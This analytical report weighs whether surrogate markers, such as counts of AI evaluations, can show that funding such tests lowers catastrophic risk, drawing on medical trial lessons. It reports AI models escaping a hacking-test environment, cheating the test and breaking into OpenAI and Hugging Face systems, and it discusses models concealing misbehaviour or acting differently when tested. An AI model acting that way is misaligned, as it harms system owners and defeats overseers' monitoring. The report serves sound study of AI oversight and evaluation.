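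The same graders measured both the prediction and the outcome, so any misbehaviour they can't detect is missing from both. Rare disasters are likely to be missing too. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million; the chance is about 10%.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped an environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. Without human instruction, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls it a "warning shot" and attributes it mainly to the models' attempts to cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that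 Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

These incidents are nowhere near catastrophes, but they are closer to the true endpoint than any test score, because the models did unauthorised things to real computers that belonged to other people.

OpenAI had already admitted to a gap in its tests on 20 July, the day it connected its models to the break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published that day, describes a model built to work on one task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the "existing pre-deployment evaluations" did not capture. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and later restored limited access.

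The Hugging Face case is a less direct test of published assessments. Labs publish these when they release a model, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. An assessment of a different product could be accurate and have no bearing on the research model.

The conditions also differed, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in its customers' versions to see what the models were capable of. It has since found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce the rate at which a model attacks the systems around it during this kind of test by more than 100-fold. An assessment of the product as customers use it could therefore have been correctly reassuring about customers but missed the danger inside the company.

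The harm happened during a dangerous-capability evaluation, the kind of test the philanthropist pays for. Her first intermediate claim, that labs run these evaluations, was true, but running this one let the models loose on another company's computers. That was an off-pathway effect, which counting completed evaluations would not detect, and her chain of claims allowed only for evaluations that help or do nothing. This doesn't show that such tests do more harm than good. OpenAI learned a great deal from this one, and afterwards paused some training and tightened its security.

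OpenAI staff had seen warning signs other than test scores. One team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI now says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident, and it is easier to detect an incident one has already studied than a new one.

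There is also very little data for testing whether safety scores predict such events. The agents at OpenAI influenced one another, so misbehavior by hundreds of them is closer to one event than to hundreds. Researchers would need many models with known scores, and a consistent record of how much each had been used and which ones caused incidents. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found that monitoring after release was underdeveloped compared with testing before it.

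The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the OpenAI case, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Everything known about the signs in May and June comes from OpenAI.

The number of incidents a company reports is only a marker, and it depends on how hard the company looks for them. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the July evaluations. It now requires them for all evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, so it may well report more incidents next year even if its models behave better.

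## Which medical safeguards can be applied to AI strategy

The philanthropist who pays for dangerous-capability evaluations therefore can't judge her success by counting incidents. She can still examine her four claims: labs run the evaluations, the results delay a release, the lab uses the delay to fix the fault, and the fix lowers the chance of catastrophe. Experiments can answer some of the questions that statisticians learned to ask about chains like this, but others require data that nobody will ever have.

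### Harm by another route

Her evaluations might help companies build more dangerous models. A forum post, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, asks how such tests make anyone safer when they show AI developers where to improve. For example, someone who wants a model that is better at hacking could train it to score well on a test of breaking into computer networks.

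To measure the effect of sharing test tasks with AI labs, testers could write 20 sets of tasks, give the labs ten chosen at random, keep the other ten private, and compare how quickly new models improve on each group. Faster improvement on the shared tasks would show that sharing them had an effect, though perhaps only because the labs had trained on those exact tasks. The comparison would not show how much the chance of catastrophe had changed.

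The evaluations might also reassure people too much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a system is safe. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't do harm with it, and the other is that evaluators will see warning signs before dangerous capabilities arrive. If either is false, a clean result could lead a lab to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

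*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each launch would still have about a 5% chance of surviving the first nine.

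An experiment could also measure this effect. Researchers could show officials the same description of a model, give a randomly chosen half a clean evaluation report as well, and ask everyone which safeguards they would require. If the report made officials much more lenient, the philanthropist would have to argue about whether the evaluations' benefits outweigh that leniency.

Another danger affects her fourth claim. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a model is safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 to the company and 10 to its customers, but causes expected harm of 200, of which the company bears a tenth. The company would gain 10 and lose 20, so it doesn't release the model. A fix then cuts the expected harm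 to 50. The company would now gain 10 and lose 5, so it releases the model, and society as a whole is 30 worse off than without the release.

The fix made the model four times safer but still caused harm, because the company would not have released the model without it. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same fix would have prevented 150 of harm. The philanthropist should therefore find out what labs do with models they know to be faulty, and the labs' past releases are some evidence.

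### Averages and the riskiest developer

The average number of evaluations could rise even if the riskiest developer ran fewer, so the philanthropist should count each developer's evaluations separately. This is easy for developers that publish their results. But a developer that tests nothing produces no evidence about how dangerous its models are, so the riskiest developer may be missing from her data.

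Even a real delay at a careful lab could make a careless one more dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, discussed this in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He said that if Anthropic slowed down, rivals who don't believe in the risks would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting ambitious researchers. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it could still be correct.

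The philanthropist could check whether rivals speed up their releases after one lab delays its own. But major releases are infrequent and companies change their plans for many reasons, so she could easily miss a real effect for years.

### Past interventions with known results

A marker is most trustworthy when researchers have already compared it with the true endpoint for many similar interventions. Schultzberg assumes that a company's next software change comes from the same population as its past ones, and calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe with which to make such a comparison.

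The philanthropist could instead look at safety tests in other industries. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky says he wishes AI safety research were like car safety research, where a test crash is a pretty good guide to a real one. Researchers can check crash-test results against deaths on the road. But some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, which cars can't do. The success of crash tests is therefore a reason to think safety tests can work, but it doesn't validate the tests used on AI models.

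The table sorts the medical tests by what she could do with them.

| Medical test | Applied to funding for evaluations | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised effect on the marker | Award grants by lottery and count the tests that labs use | Yes |
| Effect in different groups | Count evaluations and fixes at each developer | Yes, where developers publish them |
| Trial-level association | Compare many lotteries to see whether more evaluations bring more delays | Yes, for links between markers |
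| Off-pathway effects | Measure faster capability work and relaxed precautions | Partly, but only argument can weigh them against the benefits |
| Intervention class | Compare with safety testing in other industries | Only by argument |
| Prentice's criterion | Check that funding affects catastrophe only through the marker | No |
| Confirmatory trial | Count catastrophes with and without the funding | No |

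### Sign uncertainty

For the rows marked "no", she faces sign uncertainty, meaning she doesn't know whether an intervention lowers or raises the risk it is meant to lower. Drug researchers have the same problem until they count deaths in a trial, but in AI safety it may be permanent.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even research on detecting AI scheming could do tremendous harm, because people might adopt a method that fails when another would have worked, or think the problem is closer to being solved than it is. He thought the odds of doing good were "worse than 51/49" for work with the field's typical ambitions, and about 60/40 for work with a narrower aim. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrases this as a 49% chance that he is making things worse, a more precise estimate than he gave.

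The same post calls it "hidden failure" when a project has users, citations and funding but does no good or makes things worse. These signs of success show that other people have adopted the project but, like a drug's effect on a marker, they don't show that it works.

Others are more optimistic. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes evaluations among the work that might speed up AI progress, but puts the chance that AI safety work has been beneficial so far at "maybe 60%". Guest and colleagues are confident that the dangers they describe can be avoided or reduced, and that alignment work can be very beneficial overall.

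Some of the disagreement about whether a policy helps or harms comes from different estimates of the risk it addresses. For example, limiting advanced AI to a few companies might make it easier to control but give those companies too much power. Suppose this policy cuts the chance of losing control of AI by a tenth and adds one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% expects the policy to prevent five percentage points of risk and add one. Someone who puts it at 0.1% expects the policy to prevent a hundredth of a point and add one. Well-informed people hold both views, according to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in a discussion excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how safety work may backfire.

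The size of the possible harm also matters. In *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a commenter roughly estimates that a proposed law on AI training has a 4% chance of passing and would reduce the risk of doom by one percentage point, so campaigning for it reduces the risk by 0.04 points on average. The commenter adds that a badly designed law might instead raise the risk by five points. If a law that passes has more than a one-in-six chance of being that bad, the campaign does more harm than good on average.

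Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to say whether an intervention is good or bad on average without making an arbitrary choice. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. Someone who gives an intervention a 50% chance of helping could be persuaded by a small piece of good news, but a clueless person might think that any figure from 30% to 70% was equally defensible. DiGiovanni also wants people to allow for effects that nobody has thought of yet.

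### What a good result should do to her confidence

Suppose the philanthropist starts with a 55% chance that her funding helps and a 45% chance that it does harm. Her marker is the number of evaluations that labs run, and she thinks it would improve in 80% of the cases where her funding helps and 60% of the cases where it does harm. If the marker improves, Bayes' rule gives

0.55 × 0.8 ÷ (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6) = 0.44 ÷ 0.71 = 62%

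A better marker would improve in only 20% of the harmful cases, so a good result would raise her confidence to 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 83%. The table also includes two worse markers.

| Chance that the marker improves if the funding does harm | Confidence after a good result | Confidence after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 23% |
| 60% | 62% | 38% |
| 80% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 52% | 71% |

The marker in the third row is useless because it is as likely to improve when the funding does harm as when it helps. Kaur makes the same point about teams that attack models to test them. If a team breaks safe and dangerous models alike 90% of the time, its failure to break a particular model is no evidence of whether that model is safe.

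The last row could apply if the main danger is false assurance. Labs that want clean results to show regulators might run more evaluations than labs that take the results seriously, so a large increase in evaluations should make her slightly less confident.

The 60% figure could come from a mixture of two kinds of harm. Suppose that in two thirds of the harmful cases, the evaluations give false assurance and the marker improves 80% of the time, just as it does when they help. In the other third, her funding annoys the labs, so they test less, and the marker improves only 20% of the time. A good result makes the second kind of harm unlikely but doesn't distinguish false assurance from success. Even a hundred such results could not raise her confidence above 65%.

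To get past that limit, she needs a marker that would show a problem if the evaluations gave false assurance. She could check whether labs cut other safeguards after a clean evaluation, or whether an independent team still finds a fault that a lab says it has fixed.

How confident she needs to be depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the possible benefit. At 62%, the funding is worthwhile on average if the harm is less than 1.6 times the benefit, and at 83%, if it is less than 4.9 times the benefit.

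A good enough marker could help someone who is clueless. If she would accept any starting probability from 30% to 70%, the weaker marker moves the range to 36–76%, so she still can't say whether the funding is more likely to help or to harm. The better marker moves it to 63–90%. DiGiovanni could reply that the 80% and 20% are guesses too, and that a clueless person should have a range for each. In medicine, researchers can estimate these figures from past drugs, but in AI strategy they come from judgement.

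### The medical record as a reason for distrust

One could conclude from the CAST trial that AI strategists shouldn't trust markers at all. Cardiologists had a plausible theory and records of which patients died, and the drugs still killed people. AI strategists have theories but no catastrophes to check them against, so they should expect to do worse. This argument is a reconstruction, since Fleming and DeMets distrust most markers in medicine but were not writing about AI.

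There is some theoretical support for distrusting proxies. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a model of someone who cares about several things but measures only some of them. Because resources are limited, maximising the measured things drives the others to their lowest possible level. In one example, happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a total value of 6. Maximising happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 but reduces beauty to zero, so the total falls.

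But if both start at 2, the same policy raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Rewarding labs for running evaluations could similarly harm a lab that already divided its effort sensibly between testing and repairs, and slightly improve one that had neglected both. The result also assumes that people push the marker to its limit, and a funder who pays for a few more tests is far from that limit.

Distrust of markers doesn't justify doing nothing. Doctors know roughly what happens to heart-attack patients who don't take a new drug, but nobody knows what will happen without AI evaluations. Casper and colleagues warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from collecting that evidence, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used such demands to delay action. This is a good argument for measures that produce information, including most evaluations, but a weaker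 one for measures that are costly or hard to undo.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust drastic measures for a different reason. In *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

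### The medical record as a checklist

Kaur draws a more constructive lesson from medicine. After disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, medicine still considered trials informative, but concluded that a trial supports only as strong a claim as its size and design allow. Kaur applies this lesson to safety tests on AI models. Extending it to grants and laws is this report's inference, but a natural one, because the medical questions concern cause and effect rather than the human body.

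The best argument for the checklist is that it would change what the philanthropist does. She would count evaluations by developer, keep some tasks private, and find out whether labs release models they know to be faulty. None of this is expensive compared with building the evaluations.

A checklist can also make a weak case look rigorous. People who want a grant will tend to answer "probably not" when asked whether their work could do harm, so having a critic answer the questions before the funder decides would help. Even honest answers can be wrong, since the cardiologists of the 1980s knew that their drugs could be dangerous and still misjudged the risk. Answering a checklist honestly would have led them to run a trial that counted deaths, but AI strategists have no equivalent trial to run.

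### The medical record as a poor comparison

Karnofsky contrasts AI safety with medical research. Drug developers test a compound in the laboratory, then in animals and then in people, and he says each stage is reasonably predictive of the next. He gives four reasons why success in AI safety tests could be more misleading:

- An AI might behave well, or it might have learned to hide its bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his drug use.
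- It might behave well only while people have power over it, like King Lear's daughters before he gave up his throne.
- Today's models may be too limited to show the behaviour that researchers want to study.
- Future models may be so much more capable that nothing learned from earlier ones applies.

Karnofsky does not discuss surrogate endpoints, so the argument that uses his contrast to dismiss the medical record is another reconstruction. The argument's strongest point is that drugs don't react to being tested, while models, companies and governments do. A drug that lowers blood pressure in a trial will usually lower it in ordinary patients too, but a lab that runs evaluations voluntarily may stop when a competitor catches up.

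For this reason, the share of drug markers that failed shouldn't be used to estimate the share of AI markers that will. But if markers mislead people even in medicine, where the treatments don't react and researchers can count deaths, AI strategists have more need to ask the same questions. The comparison therefore best supports using the medical safeguards as a checklist, as long as nobody treats a completed checklist as a validated marker.

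### Lesser harms as outcomes

Perhaps the philanthropist can count smaller harms instead of catastrophes. In the discussion about charity evaluators, a biosecurity researcher objected to the claim that such work has no concrete feedback, because "projects have earlier steps". His project aims to detect new pandemics early, and he can already test how well it identifies known viruses. The reply was that he would still have to guess whether the next catastrophic pandemic will come from a known virus, and how much early detection would help.

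Real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are most useful when a catastrophe would probably happen by the same route. If models escape from test environments less often after labs improve their security, the better security would probably also hinder a more dangerous model.

But the number of small harms can fall while the risk of large ones rises. Suppose clumsy models cause 100 incidents a year, and models that conceal what they are doing cause two. Training that eliminates 90 of the first kind and adds two of the second would cut the total from 102 to 14, but double the kind more likely to lead to catastrophe. If people never notice the concealed incidents, the recorded total would fall from 100 to 10. Lesser harms are therefore still surrogate markers for catastrophe, and the philanthropist should count them by type.

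### Mechanism as evidence

People in AI strategy could rely on knowing how an intervention works, just as engineers trust a new bridge before anyone has driven across it because they understand why it stands up.

The cardiologists' mechanism was plausible but incomplete, and a long chain of claims is especially likely to fail. If each of the philanthropist's four claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all four are true. That figure covers the intended benefit but no off-pathway effects.

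Mechanisms are more convincing when they have fewer steps. Guest and colleagues recommend strong security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that reckless people can't steal and release them. A thief who can't copy the weights can't run the model, regardless of what anyone believes about AI risk. By comparison, a claim that evaluations will make a company more cautious relies on predicting the decisions of its managers, competitors and regulators.

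Understanding mechanisms also helps identify harms. The philanthropist can predict, without waiting for data, that a public test of hacking skill will help people train hackers. She should look as hard for mechanisms that would make her funding backfire as for ones that would make it work.

### Provisional acceptance

As a compromise modeled on accelerated approval, a funder could pay for the evaluations now and set a date and a rule for stopping. For example, she could fund them for two years and continue only if labs have used at least half of the tests and an independent team can no longer find the faults that labs say they fixed. She would also stop if labs had cut other safeguards after tests found no problems.

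Such a rule can be valuable even with imperfect markers. Suppose the funding would otherwise last ten years, and each year does one unit of good if the funding helps or one unit of harm if it doesn't. At 55% confidence that it helps, ten years of funding is worth 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 unit on average. The table shows the funding's average value if she stops after two years whenever the marker has not improved. As before, the marker improves in 80% of the helpful cases.

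| Rule | Marker improves in harmful cases | Average value, if harm stops with the funding | Average value, if all the harm is done at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stop if the marker has not improved | 60% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Stop if the marker has not improved | 20% | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the harm stops when the funding does, even the weaker marker makes the rule worthwhile. If the harm is irreversible, the rule makes things worse, because it ends some helpful programmes and prevents no harm. A funder can easily stop a grant, for example, but nobody can retract a set of hacking tasks once it is published. Guest and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the ability to change or end the use of an AI system if evidence of serious problems emerges.

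Laws are harder to classify. Karnofsky warns that giving a government the option to act is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when it uses the option. An expiry date would help only if a later government let the law expire.

Someone also has to enforce the rule. Anthropic wrote its own commitment to pause and later removed it, and drug companies have often finished their confirmatory trials years late. The philanthropist could avoid this by publishing the criteria in advance and giving an outside group the power to end the grant. But she can only get more results on markers by her deadline, whereas a drug company's confirmatory trial measures whether patients benefit, so the grant's approval will remain provisional however many times she renews it.
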